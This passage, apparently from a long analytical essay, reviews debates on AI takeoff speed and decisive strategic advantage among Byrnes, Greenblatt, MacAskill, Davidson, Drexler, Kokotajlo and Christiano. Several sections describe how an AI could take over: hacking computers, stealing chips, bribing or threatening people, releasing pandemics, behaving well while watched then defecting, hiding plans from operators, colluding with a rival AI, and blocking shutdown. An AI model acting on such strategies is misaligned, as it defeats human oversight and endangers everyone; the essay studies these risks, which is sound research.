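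The research estimate depends on how Byrnes thinks a new method would develop. Language models learn by imitating human writing, so they become useful early, but he thinks they can't go far beyond existing human knowledge. A brain-like system would learn more like AlphaZero, from scratch. It would attract little attention until it could do something language models can't, and by then its developers would have solved nearly every problem on the way to superintelligence. In the extreme case, one training run could go from unimpressive to superintelligent within a week.

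Byrnes counts the two years from when the method first does something impressive, before it reaches human level. The climb from human level to vastly superhuman would take up only part of that time, so the scenario could still be a foom.

He also expects the developers not to release anything before they reach superintelligence. Training would be so cheap that they would have little need for revenue, and an engineer preparing the current version for customers could instead be building a much better one. Superintelligence would therefore appear in a world much like the present one, with better chips and language models but without years of economic upheaval as a warning.

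### A takeoff without self-improvement

In Yudkowsky's 2008 argument, much of the speed came from an AI improving itself. Byrnes thinks this could happen but isn't necessary for his scenario. In terms of Bostrom's formula, people who expect language models to take off suddenly usually think that the difficulty of improving AI is high and rising, but that the effort going into it will rise even faster once AIs do the research. Byrnes expects the difficulty to be low once someone has the right algorithm, so a small team working at an ordinary pace would be enough.

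Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky's emphasis on AI research by AIs is misplaced. An AI good enough to do that research would have gained the skill through a general competence that also made it good at everything else, so the critical step would already have happened. Self-improvement would only shorten the last part of a short process. Byrnes sees plenty of other ways for an AI to surpass people after that step, including more neurons, faster thinking and copies that share what they learn.

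Byrnes is a useful case for the common-cause explanation because he drops self-improvement and still holds all three claims. If self-improvement tied them together, dropping it should undermine at least the fast takeoff. His argument does need a compact, general method that becomes easy to improve once found. His post also shows the limits of the explanation, because people who expect AIs to speed up research on language models can reach a fast takeoff without believing in a simple core. In a survey, they would weaken the correlation between the compact view and belief in a sudden takeoff.

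### How much work would remain

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote one of the most detailed replies under *Foom & Doom 1*. He argued that a simple method can still take years to get right. He wrote that a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, yet researchers needed many years to bring the models to their present level. He also expected developers to build a weak version of any new method before a strong one, and to run it on huge clusters of chips long before anyone could run it on a gaming card. He thought that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on one card, someone with far more hardware would have a system able to automate large parts of AI research.

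Byrnes answered that his claim was only about the gap between an impressive system and a superintelligent one. The years of weak versions would come earlier, while hardly anyone was paying attention. Another commenter asked why the later stage should be short. Evolution works through small changes that each have to be useful, the commenter argued, so the brain may combine, say, twenty separate innovations. Researchers who had found half of them might have an AI that matched an unskilled worker, or one that matched an expert at enormous cost, and still need years to find the rest.

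Byrnes thinks a system without the essential parts wouldn't do anything impressive. Someone else supported this by comparing it to a steam engine. Engineers developed the steam engine through cruder machines that worked, but a person copying a modern one part by part may get no motion until the last part is in place. The analogy shows that progress could come all at once, but researchers don't have to copy the brain in an unhelpful order. Evolution found at least one order in which the partial versions worked, and companies have good reasons to look for another.

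Greenblatt also expected developers to mix new methods with existing ones. Even if the brain imitates less than a language model does, engineers could train a brain-like system on vast amounts of human writing, which would make it useful sooner and spread its progress over a longer time. Byrnes thought imitation would hinder learning. When Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means, and she would learn less if she had a reflex to repeat his words. Greenblatt replied that people do learn from one another's behaviour, and that developers only have to find some way to use the data. Greenblatt's argument is stronger, because Byrnes rules out one crude form of imitation and developers could try many others.

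Byrnes also compared language models to older Go programs, which played fairly well until DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed them with a better approach. Greenblatt replied that this comparison implies language models will do a large share of human work before the new method arrives, and that the new method will then need a year or two and enormous computing power. That change would be sudden, but it would hardly come from a small project with few resources.

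He estimated that AlphaZero would have needed 30 to 300 times more computation to go from a skilled human's level, 2 standard deviations above the median player, to a strongly superhuman level, about 7.5 above. But he expected future AIs near the level of top humans to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations from each tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, the same climb would take nearly 40,000 times more computation. A team that had reached human level on ten chips would need about 3,000 chips at the upper end of his AlphaZero range, a cluster that many companies could rent. At the slower rate it would need about 400,000, which would restrict the last stage to a few giant companies unless the algorithm improved.

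Byrnes returned to the question in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks machine learning researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. The opposing view is that there are always many improvements left, which take thousands of person-years to find and together multiply efficiency many times over. Byrnes argued that the record of language models fits his view. He estimated that, apart from the Transformer itself and the proper settings for training it, better core algorithms had made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year.

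Byrnes warned that he had no experience of training language models and that the analogy was weak evidence either way. He also counted several kinds of progress as separate from the core algorithm, including better training data, longer inputs and more efficient use of chips. For example, a recent program matched GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at a 600th of the cost. He attributed a factor of 5 in that saving to better learning algorithms, 8 to better data, 6 to cheaper hardware and 2.5 to other optimisations. He thinks a brain-like system wouldn't need much of this work because it would use little computation and wouldn't depend on training data for its abilities. But whether it would have those properties is part of the dispute, and the record of language models can't settle that.

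Greenblatt put the chance of the basement scenario at about 3%, or slightly higher out of deference to people who think it more likely. In that scenario, a team with fewer than 32 H100 chips takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI. He gave about 10% to a jump equal to at least two years of ordinary progress before AIs can fully automate AI research. He said he expected a slower takeoff mostly because he thinks computing power drives progress and bad versions of a technology usually precede good ones. His expectation didn't depend much on whether language models lead to superintelligence. So Byrnes's single premise doesn't account for the whole disagreement, which also depends on views about how technologies develop.

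### What the advantage consists of

Byrnes's argument for a decisive strategic advantage starts from "free energy", a term he takes from Yudkowsky and Christiano. It means unused opportunities to gain power, such as poorly defended computers, chips that can be rented cheaply and people who are easy to manipulate. The amount of free energy depends on the abilities of whoever is looking for it, so a superintelligence might find a great deal to exploit in a world where a clever human would find nothing.

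Christiano had suggested that well-behaved AIs could gradually use up these opportunities, leaving little for a dangerous one. Byrnes doubts this would work. He thinks a superintelligence could outbid or crush all the AIs of ordinary human ability, even if they had been spreading through the economy for five years before it arrived. If AIs of genius level came in between, he says, at least one step would still be large enough for the new system to overwhelm everything before it. Avoiding this would require a far more gradual process than he finds plausible, but he bases that judgement on his earlier estimates of speed. Anyone who accepts Greenblatt's account of weak versions and large clusters can expect many small steps.

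In the comments, Byrnes said he thought an AI with such an advantage could earn or steal large sums and break into most of the world's computers within days or weeks. It could then get people to stop rival projects and release new pandemics by hiring, bribing, tricking or threatening them. One reader objected that destroying civilisation would also destroy the power grid and supply chains the AI depended on, so it would first have to automate much of the economy, which would take time. Byrnes asked him to imagine a single AI, as clever as John von Neumann, running on one chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Every chip the robots salvaged would run another copy, and chips and solar panels last for decades. The reader accepted that an AI with its own power supply could rebuild, though painfully and slowly.

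This exchange makes advanced nanotechnology less important to the argument, but it doesn't show that an AI would want to strike. Byrnes argues in the companion post that a brain-like AI would be indifferent to human lives unless researchers make a conceptual breakthrough first. His case that an AI would take control therefore depends on his view of its motives as well as his view of how intelligence works.

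### Tens of thousands of actors, one winner

The weakest part of the case is the claim that one AI would end up with no close rivals. If tens of thousands of people could train a superintelligence, it is hard to see why only one of them would get to use it. Byrnes's argument about gradual steps explains how a superintelligence would beat weaker AIs, but not how it would beat a rival superintelligence a week behind.

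He answers that the first system would stop the others. An AI that steals chips can run more copies of itself, and those copies can steal more chips, which he compares to the spread of zombies in a film. It could also sabotage its rivals' projects. He thinks a ban on secret AI development wouldn't help, because a small group with a few chips could ignore it, and publishing the method would make the takeoff even faster.

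Whether this works depends on the size of the lead. Suppose several groups are developing the method independently, and each is equally likely to succeed on any day of a two-year period. With ten groups, the average gap between the first success and the second is 66 days. With a hundred it is about a week, and with a thousand it is less than a day. The tens of thousands in Byrnes's estimate are those who could train a system once the method was known, and far fewer would be trying to discover it. But he also says researchers in this area publish their papers and code openly, so the leading groups would probably start with much the same knowledge and code.

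A short lead can be decisive if power grows quickly enough. If the first AI doubled the number of chips it controlled every day, a one-week lead would give it 128 times as many as an equally capable rival. If each doubling took a month, the same lead would give it only about 18% more. Byrnes's estimate that an AI could break into most computers within days or weeks suggests very fast growth at first, but the growth would slow once the easiest targets were gone or defenders began disconnecting their machines.

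Byrnes's low estimates of the computation and research needed therefore support the case for speed but weaken the case for a single winner. If a working algorithm leaked, a rival could catch up with only a few weeks of training. Byrnes says that deliberate caution would be possible only if one group had excellent secrecy and a long lead, and he seems not to expect either.

If several superintelligences arrived within days of each other, people would still have little control over events. The AIs might fight, divide the world between them or act together against humanity, and governments wouldn't have had time to prepare in any of these cases. Byrnes mentions the worry that a world with many powerful AIs could also end in disaster, because they might fail to coordinate over destructive technologies. He doesn't say which danger he thinks is worse.

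## MacAskill, Davidson and Drexler: rapid progress without a single winner

Byrnes derives a fast takeoff from an algorithm that nobody has discovered, and he has trouble explaining why only one group would benefit from it. Other writers expect very rapid progress from methods that companies already use, without concluding that one system must win. They include the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Tom Davidson, who both write for the research organisation Forethought, and Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology. All three think AI will be very powerful and may improve quickly, so those two beliefs aren't enough to make someone expect a dominant actor.

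### A century of research in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably compress a hundred years of technological progress into less than ten. Their argument starts from research effort, the total amount of thinking that goes into science and technology, and doesn't depend on a new insight into intelligence. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In March 2025 they estimated that the number of chips available for running AI was multiplying by about 2.5 a year, and that better software let each chip do about ten times as much work as the year before. Together these gains would multiply the number of AI workers at a given level of ability by 25 every year.

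This growth makes little difference to science while AI does only a small share of the research. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI systems will probably match the combined effort of the world's ten million or so human researchers within twenty years, and total effort would then grow at the AI rate. In their model, making a century of progress in a decade takes about 600 times as much research effort, because discoveries get harder and researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. Even in their conservative scenario, in which training runs stop growing and AI doesn't speed up its own development, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over ten years.

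Research effort doesn't translate directly into technology, since a drug trial takes months or years however clever its designer is. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could plan better experiments, reuse old data and run simulations, and that very fast progress in mathematics and computing could make up for slow fields. This is a fair defence of their claim about average progress, but a takeover depends more on progress in weapons and manufacturing, which rely on physical experiments.

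Their scenario is also slower than a foom. If companies start with 100,000 AI systems that each do the work of a human expert, and that number grows 25-fold a year, it reaches ten million in about 17 months and the number of people alive in three and a half years. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the real pace could be faster, because the systems would also get smarter.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that general intelligence is powerful and expect AI to surpass the best human researchers in nearly every important field. Compactness plays no part in their argument. They mention that language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does by adulthood. Byrnes attributes this kind of gap to a missing algorithm, while MacAskill and Moorhouse see it as room for further efficiency gains.

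They leave open whether there will be a single winner. They warn that one country, company or even person could end up with almost all power, for example by building an army of robots that never refuse an order. But they think governments can make this less likely, for instance by spreading data centres across several democracies. In their account, faster progress makes the danger more urgent, but whether it happens depends largely on political choices.

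### When software speeds up its own improvement

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that systems able to do all AI research could set off runaway progress by improving AI software, even if nobody built another chip. Training a new system takes months and experiments use a great deal of computing power, but they conclude that workarounds may exist for both obstacles.

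Whether the loop accelerates depends on the returns to research. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If AI does all the research and doubling efficiency doubles research speed, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. At r = 1, every doubling takes equally long. At r = 1.2, each takes about 11% less time than the last, and at r = 0.8, about 19% more.

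Small differences in r greatly change how long progress takes. If the first doubling takes three months, a thousandfold improvement takes 19 months at r = 1.2, 30 months at r = 1, and more than six years at r = 0.8. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that estimates from several kinds of software generally put r above 1, and they give roughly even odds that the loop would accelerate.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, combined these returns with three other inputs: the initial speed-up from automating research, the distance to the physical limits of software, and the loss from having many researchers work in parallel. In Forethought's summary, a software explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. One of the two researchers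 conceded in a discussion of the paper that the estimate of the limits was especially speculative, and that it would be fair to put more weight on dramatic outcomes. The figures are therefore rough, but a researcher who puts them forward is taking something close to a fast takeoff seriously.

*Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) compares a feedback loop in which AI improves only software with one in which it also improves the design and manufacture of chips. The software loop could run inside one company's data centres, so it would probably concentrate power in one company or country. A loop that included chip factories would involve many firms and countries, and would spread power more widely. Someone who thinks software alone can drive an intelligence explosion therefore has a reason to expect both speed and concentration, whether or not intelligence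 has a compact recipe.

### Many services and no unified agent

Drexler accepts that AI could improve recursively, but he doubts that the improvement would happen inside one system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he pointed out that AI research consists of loosely connected jobs, such as designing training algorithms, writing benchmarks and laying out chips. None of these jobs requires a mind that can do everything. If AI can eventually do any human task, it can do each of these, and automating each one speeds up the rest. Progress could become explosively fast even if no program ever rewrote itself.

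Drexler used the term "comprehensive AI services" for a collection of specialised systems that together could do any task, including building new systems on request. In Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, by contrast, one AI improves itself and gains all the new abilities.

Drexler separated the ability to learn from competence, which people usually have together, and this bears directly on the common-cause explanation. A bright child learns quickly but knows little, and an expert who could no longer form memories would still be an expert. AI developers routinely separate the two when they train a system, freeze it and release it. Drexler also thought developers could produce a very short, general learning program by having AI systems compete to write the smallest one. Given enough computing power and practice tasks, the program could grow into separate systems for translation, spacecraft design or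 proving theorems. The program itself would contain almost no knowledge of the world, so it would have no basis for planning a conquest.

A person can therefore believe in a compact recipe for intelligence without believing that it produces one all-powerful agent. The weak point in Drexler's view is that a developer could use the same recipe to train an agent with broad knowledge. Language models have also turned out more general than his picture of separate services suggested, since one model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler did not rule out dangerous agents, but he expected powerful services to come first and give people a means of defence.

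Drexler distinguished a "supercapability" from what Bostrom had called a "superpower". A superpower is a strategic ability that exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so only one agent at a time can have a given superpower. A supercapability is an ability that is enormous by present standards. If ten countries had AI systems that could break into any computer built in 2019, all ten would have a supercapability, but none would have a superpower if the others had equally good systems defending newer computers.

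Drexler imagined a world that could survive alongside hostile superintelligent agents because its AI systems had spent a long time simulating attacks and building defences, with far more resources than any attacker. He acknowledged that his sketch raised more questions than it answered. One difficulty is that defenders may have only months to prepare if progress is as fast as he thought possible.

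He also conceded that rapid progress with proprietary tools could put the leading group far enough ahead to have a decisive advantage. So he rejected the inference that recursive improvement would produce a dominant AI system, but left open the possibility that a company or country could become dominant.

### Growth rate times lead time

The size of that gap depends on how fast capability grows and how far behind the next group is. Suppose a leader and a follower go through exactly the same steps, with the follower some months behind. If capability multiplies by g every year and the lead is L years, then:

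leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = g^L

Taking logarithms turns the right-hand side into growth rate times lead time, so the same proportional increase in either has the same effect. With a two-month lead, L is one sixth of a year. If capability grows 10 times a year, the leader has 10^(1/6), or about 1.5, times the follower's capability. If it grows 1,000 times a year, the leader has 1,000^(1/6), or about 3.2, times as much.

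| Growth per year | Two-month lead | Six-month lead | One-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times (MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative rate) | 1.3 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 10 times | 1.5 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 25 times (their estimate of the rate in 2025) | 1.7 | 5 | 25 |
| 1,000 times | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |

The meaning of a ratio of 3.2 depends on what is being measured. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden cite Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of what a millionfold improvement in software might bring: a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times faster and considerably more capable. On a logarithmic scale, 3.2 is one twelfth of the way to a million. If the gains came evenly along that scale, the leader would have about 1.8 times as many AI researchers as the follower, each about 12% faster and slightly more capable. The leader would need a two-year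 lead to be a millionfold ahead at this growth rate.

A ratio of 3.2 would probably not be decisive against a follower that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. It would also be less of an advantage against several followers. Four groups, each two months behind, would together have more capability than the leader, and they might well form a coalition if the leader looked threatening.

A small ratio could be decisive if it let the leader cross an important threshold first. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a missile defence good enough to let a nuclear power attack without fear of retaliation. A state that designed such a system two months before its rival would have a decisive advantage if it could build and use it within those two months. But faster research doesn't necessarily speed up construction. If the defence took a year to build, the follower would catch up in research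 with ten months left to build its own, hide its missiles or attack first.

The formula also shows why the compact view doesn't settle whether there will be a single winner. People who hold that view will usually expect a high growth rate, but the length of the lead depends much more on secrecy, trade and law, and they can disagree about those. Hanson's emulation economy, for example, combines very fast growth with technology that spreads quickly.

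### How compounding could widen a lead

The calculation assumes that growth is exponential, and the gap can widen greatly if the growth rate rises. Suppose capability follows the curve 1/(T − t), which the earlier equation for self-improvement gives when k = 2. Time t is in months, and T is the date at which the formula becomes infinite. If the follower stays two months behind, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is 1 + 2/(T − t). The leader is only 17% ahead a year before T, but has twice the follower's capability two months before T and nearly ten times one week before.

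Davidson applied this reasoning to whole economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative sizes. But if AI and robots can do nearly all work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, which produce more output, and growth may speed up as the economy gets larger. The largest economy would then pull away from the rest. It could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output and so gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone.

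He then considered why this might fail. Countries that trade act somewhat like a single economy, so if the United States produced 25% of world output, the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to begin with. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might get there. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he reckons a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (The figure makes sense if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3.)

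Breaking off trade would also be expensive, since no country has the whole supply chain for advanced chips. But even if this cut every country's output to a third, the largest economy would still be the largest, and it would soon recover if output doubled every few weeks.

Davidson found the spread of technology a much stronger objection, because the leader has to make discoveries that others can copy. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American companies would have strong reasons to use their AI to improve factories in Germany, for example, and the new robots would then be in Germany. A government could block such deals only by giving up a great deal of income. He concluded that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He was unsure whether any country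 would do this, and thought the most likely case was an American-led alliance trying to outgrow authoritarian countries.

Davidson considered a single company less likely to succeed. In his example, the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of productive equipment and buildings, and a company that acquires $1 trillion and doubles it every month has $512 trillion after nine months. At one doubling a year, his estimate for the period just after human-level AI, it would have only about $1.7 trillion. He later decided that AI after a software explosion was the better comparison, which made the faster rate more plausible. Even then, the company would need to keep its monopoly on advanced AI for most of a year without governments intervening.

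### How secrecy could lengthen it

Davidson's main objection depends on secrets continuing to leak, and automation might change that. A commenter under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that once AI systems do all the research, no human employee knows the important secrets and no human spy can join the team. The commenter also expected the leader's defences against hacking to improve faster than its rivals' attacks. On this view, even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or imposed a severe trade embargo.

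In the formula, longer secrecy raises the ratio just as faster growth does. With 1,000-fold growth a year, lengthening the lead from two months to four raises the ratio from 3.2 to 10. The argument for longer secrecy is convincing about human leaks but weaker about the leader's products. Davidson notes that customers can train their own AI on the answers of a system they pay to use, and that rivals can take apart any robot or chip they buy. He also thinks that OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early model trained to reason at length, made it much easier for others to reproduce because it showed what was possible. To avoid all this, the leader would have to sell almost nothing abroad, and would then have to build its own factories with the resources it had at home.

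Secrecy also protects a lead only while there is something left to discover. If software reached its limits after a year, the follower would reach them a few months later, when the leader might have built only a few of the factories it needed. Davidson expects other countries to eventually catch up even with one that produces 90% of the world's output, unless that country has used its lead to take something they can't copy. His example is energy in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's output reaches the Earth. He doesn't settle whether a country with 60% of the world's economy could claim nearly all of that energy or only about 60% of it.

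## Kokotajlo, Christiano and Critch: takeover without a sudden leap

Davidson's leading country outgrows the world only if it can stop others from copying its technology. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and now directs the AI Futures Project, had earlier made a similar case for a single AI project. Christiano, who took over the gradualist side of the debate from Hanson, had said the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people inferred that rivals would always be close enough behind the leader to restrain it. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's picture of gradual progress for the sake of argument and still gave a single project or AI at least a 30% chance of becoming able to take over the world.

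### A thirty-year lead at higher speed

Kokotajlo's argument starts from his view that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of thirty years earlier. He used the Elo scale from chess, in which a lead of 400 points gives about a 90% chance of winning, to put Germany in 1939 about 400 points above the whole world of 1910. He also noted that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and that any great power of 1910 could have taken Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had let it.

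If a thirty-year lead was enough then, and everything happens 10 to 100 times faster in the age of AI, a lead of four months to three years should be enough. Kokotajlo thought that gaps of about a year were normal between technology projects. He admitted that he was no historian, and the ratings are guesses. Even after defeating the armies of 1910, Germany would still have had to occupy the rest of the world.

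Hanson had asked how one project could innovate faster than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo answered that it doesn't have to. Every project can use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones, so the project with the largest secret hoard is ahead of each rival, even if the rest of the world discovers far more in total.

He thought keeping the hoard secret for a few years was feasible. Leaks depend on people and institutions, which wouldn't speed up 10 or 100 times because research did. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery from spreading abroad, but a whole economy leaks much more than one company. The leader also wouldn't have to sell its discoveries to survive, since DeepMind was then losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year.

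He imagined the leader's advantage shrinking to six months partway through the transition, and equated this with a lead of 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution. That range is too high. If the transition runs 10 to 100 times faster than the Industrial Revolution, six months corresponds to 5 to 50 years, and only the upper part of that range reaches the thirty years his argument needs.

### Why a lead shrinks as progress speeds up

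Within a few months Kokotajlo found a larger mistake, which he explained in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

Suppose a field produces 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 secret ones, a three-year lead. The field then speeds up tenfold, mostly through discoveries that everyone can use. The leader is still a little over 300 ideas ahead, but its rivals can now find 300 ideas in less than four months. By Kokotajlo's own estimate, a tenfold speed-up requires a lead of about three years.

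He compared the projects to two cars joining a motorway. If both accelerate under their own power, the one that set off three seconds earlier stays three seconds ahead, though the distance between them grows. If 90% of the acceleration comes from a wind blowing on both cars, the gap in seconds shrinks a lot. Multiplying growth rate by lead time therefore gives the right gap between two groups when each makes all its own progress, but exaggerates it when most progress is public.

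Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, but he still thought that one corporation doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. He expected the company, already controlled by AIs, to gain control of the government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some "skullduggery", rather than by fighting the United States. Christiano had agreed that a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could.

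One reader suggested that spying and leaking might not keep up with research, which would make hoarding easier than in any earlier industrial transition. Kokotajlo agreed and thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in the past, but he was no longer sure the effect was strong enough. He now thought the most plausible disaster was a version of one Christiano had described, in which many AI systems turn on people together.

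### A dominant actor built from computing power

Kokotajlo returned to the idea of a single leading project in *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario he wrote with four co-authors. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds the largest data centres and keeps its best systems for its own research. In March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of one system, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times human speed. That is 1.5 million programmer-years of work in a calendar year. *Foom & Doom 1* puts the research behind the scenario's superintelligence at millions of person-years.

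This picture partly avoids the mistake of 2019. Once a company's own AI systems make most of its discoveries, little of its progress comes from discoveries made elsewhere, and its lead in months can hold steady. Computing power then matters more than secrecy about any one idea, because a rival with a tenth of the chips can run only a tenth as many AI researchers. The lead is still fragile. In the scenario, China steals one of OpenBrain's systems and stays only months behind.

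In the darker of the two endings, OpenBrain's AI makes a deal with its weaker Chinese counterpart, and they later kill almost everyone with biological weapons. AI goes from superhuman programming to superintelligence in less than a year, so the scenario nearly fits all three claims. But it doesn't rely on a simple undiscovered algorithm. Someone who expects existing methods to keep improving if enough AI researchers work on them can reach nearly the same conclusions as Byrnes.

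Kokotajlo has kept changing his forecasts. In April 2026 he wrote that his group planned to update its estimates of timelines and takeoff speeds about every quarter (Kokotajlo, 2026). He also co-wrote a policy plan, "AI 2040". As Lawfare describes it, the United States and China would delay superintelligence by being extremely open with each other about their AI research. This openness would also make it harder for any one project to hoard ideas.

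### What Christiano means by a slow takeoff

Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, several times faster than the economy has grown in recent decades. He expected AI to transform the world before anyone built a superintelligence, so the most dangerous systems would arrive in a society already in upheaval. The name "slow takeoff" therefore misleads people who take it to mean that AI will matter later.

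The definition doesn't always match the usual meaning of foom. Suppose the world economy doubles between 2030 and 2034, and in 2035 an AI goes from human level to vastly superhuman in three months. Christiano's test would count this as a slow takeoff, though it includes a foom. Or suppose regulators keep AI out of hospitals and factories for a decade while laboratories improve it step by step. There might then be no four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling, which the test would count as a fast takeoff even though the technology had advanced gradually.

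Christiano also expects progress to speed up sharply towards the end. In his online debate with Yudkowsky (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he said that once AI had made the whole field of AI research twice as fast, it might take another six months for the speed to double again, and then three. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, the field would be moving at 8 times its original speed after nine months and 16 times after ten and a half. All the remaining doublings would fit into the next six weeks, so something would have to stop them. Under this pattern, research speeds up gradually at first, but the last stage could be too quick for governments to follow.

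### The 2021 exchange

Christiano argues that progress toward extremely powerful AI will be gradual, because before anyone builds such a system, someone will build a slightly worse one that has nearly as much effect. If a certain sum buys an AI that could take over the world, half that sum six months earlier should have bought one that earned enormous profits, and someone would have built it.

Yudkowsky agreed that worse versions would exist but denied that they would have nearly as much effect. He argued that chimpanzees have most of the machinery of the human brain but far less than a tenth of the impact, and that nobody launched a currency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year before Bitcoin and did a tenth of its business. He also imagined an AI that could hide 95% of its plans from its operators. It would wait, whereas one that could hide everything would strike, so a small gain in ability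 could greatly change the outcome.

Yudkowsky also objected that regulation would limit AI's effect on the economy. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and most of the delay comes from getting permission to sell it. A cleverer AI would run into the same obstacles, so he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until the day everyone died. If he is right about regulation, a four-year doubling may not happen even if AI has been improving steadily, which would make Christiano's definition a poor early warning.

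Christiano replied that an AI able to foom in a day would have had a predecessor, years earlier, that could foom in a month and would have done so first. He attributed sudden leaps such as DeepMind's success at Go to a large laboratory entering a field that individual programmers had led. He expected AI as a whole to attract trillions of dollars, which would leave few easy discoveries for one team to make. But he thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds.

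Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a bet. Christiano guessed that Codex, OpenAI's program for writing code, would soon earn under $10 million a year and then double its income annually. That would come to at most $320 million in 2026, and sales of AI coding tools have grown far faster. Yudkowsky can't claim much credit for this, since he had said he wouldn't be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two.

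Yudkowsky and Christiano did disagree about speed because they disagreed about intelligence. Yudkowsky suggested that the dangerous system might be the first to reach "the real core of generality". Christiano thought this and similar models were "bonkers". The common-cause explanation predicts this pattern, in which Yudkowsky accepted both a compact core and a sudden leap and Christiano rejected both. But the contrast is a matter of degree, as Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* reported that he later described his view on a podcast as "a little bit less" extreme than Yudkowsky's.

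### A whimper and a bang

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described two ways humanity might lose control without a sudden leap, which he called going out "with a whimper" and "with a bang". He thought the usual picture, in which one malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone, was probably wrong.

The whimper comes from goals that are easy to measure. A police force can experiment until reported crime falls, but it can't easily test whether people are safer. AI would make every institution much better at improving whatever it measures. The police might then suppress complaints, companies manipulate their customers, and investors surround themselves with advisers who persuade them that their money is doing good. People would correct some of this at first. As the system grew more complicated, they would need AI to make the corrections too, and that AI would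 also be optimizing for something easy to measure. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. Humanity might lose control gradually rather than on a particular day.

Christiano's "bang" scenario requires AI systems that seek influence. He expected such systems to appear partly because influence helps with a wide variety of goals, so a system needn't value it for its own sake. Training rewards good behaviour, and a system that wants influence has good reason to behave well while anyone is watching, so developers might reward such systems without recognising them. Christiano didn't know how often this would happen, but he thought these systems would be very hard to root out once they could outwit the people and programs checking them.

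The systems would be useful and harmless for years. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might leave society too weak to recover if its machines failed. At that point the systems would have more to gain from defecting than from cooperating. A few would fail first, and the disruption would spread to others. Christiano called this a correlated automation failure.

Most of the danger comes from the failures being correlated. Suppose a country runs on 1,000 automated systems, and each has a 1% chance of failing in any year. If the failures are independent, about ten systems fail each year, and people can replace them. If all 1,000 share a weakness that some shock triggers in one year out of a hundred, the average is still ten failures a year, but nothing fails in 99 of those years and everything fails at once in the other. Small accidents give little warning of such a risk, and Christiano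 worried that fixing them quickly might even prevent the larger warning that would make people act.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he explained why people couldn't simply switch the machines off. He imagined that humanity had delegated its work to 100 billion AI workers, about twelve for every person alive. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the system could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. In this scenario, general intelligence needn't be compact for AI to take over. People would already have handed over factories, administration and much of their armed forces, so a collective refusal by the machines would have the same effect as the brilliant plan in Yudkowsky's story.

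Christiano wrote in *What failure looks like* that with a fast enough takeoff, his expectations would move towards the usual picture, and the same problems would occur inside one laboratory. His talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* covers many factors that make disaster more likely, and he told the audience that he could remove almost any of them and some risk would remain.

His later estimates also allow for a long delay. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out his 22% probability of an AI takeover. Of this, 15 points come from systems that people build, and 7 points, almost a third of the total, come from a later takeover by smarter systems that those AIs build.

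### Competition without a culprit

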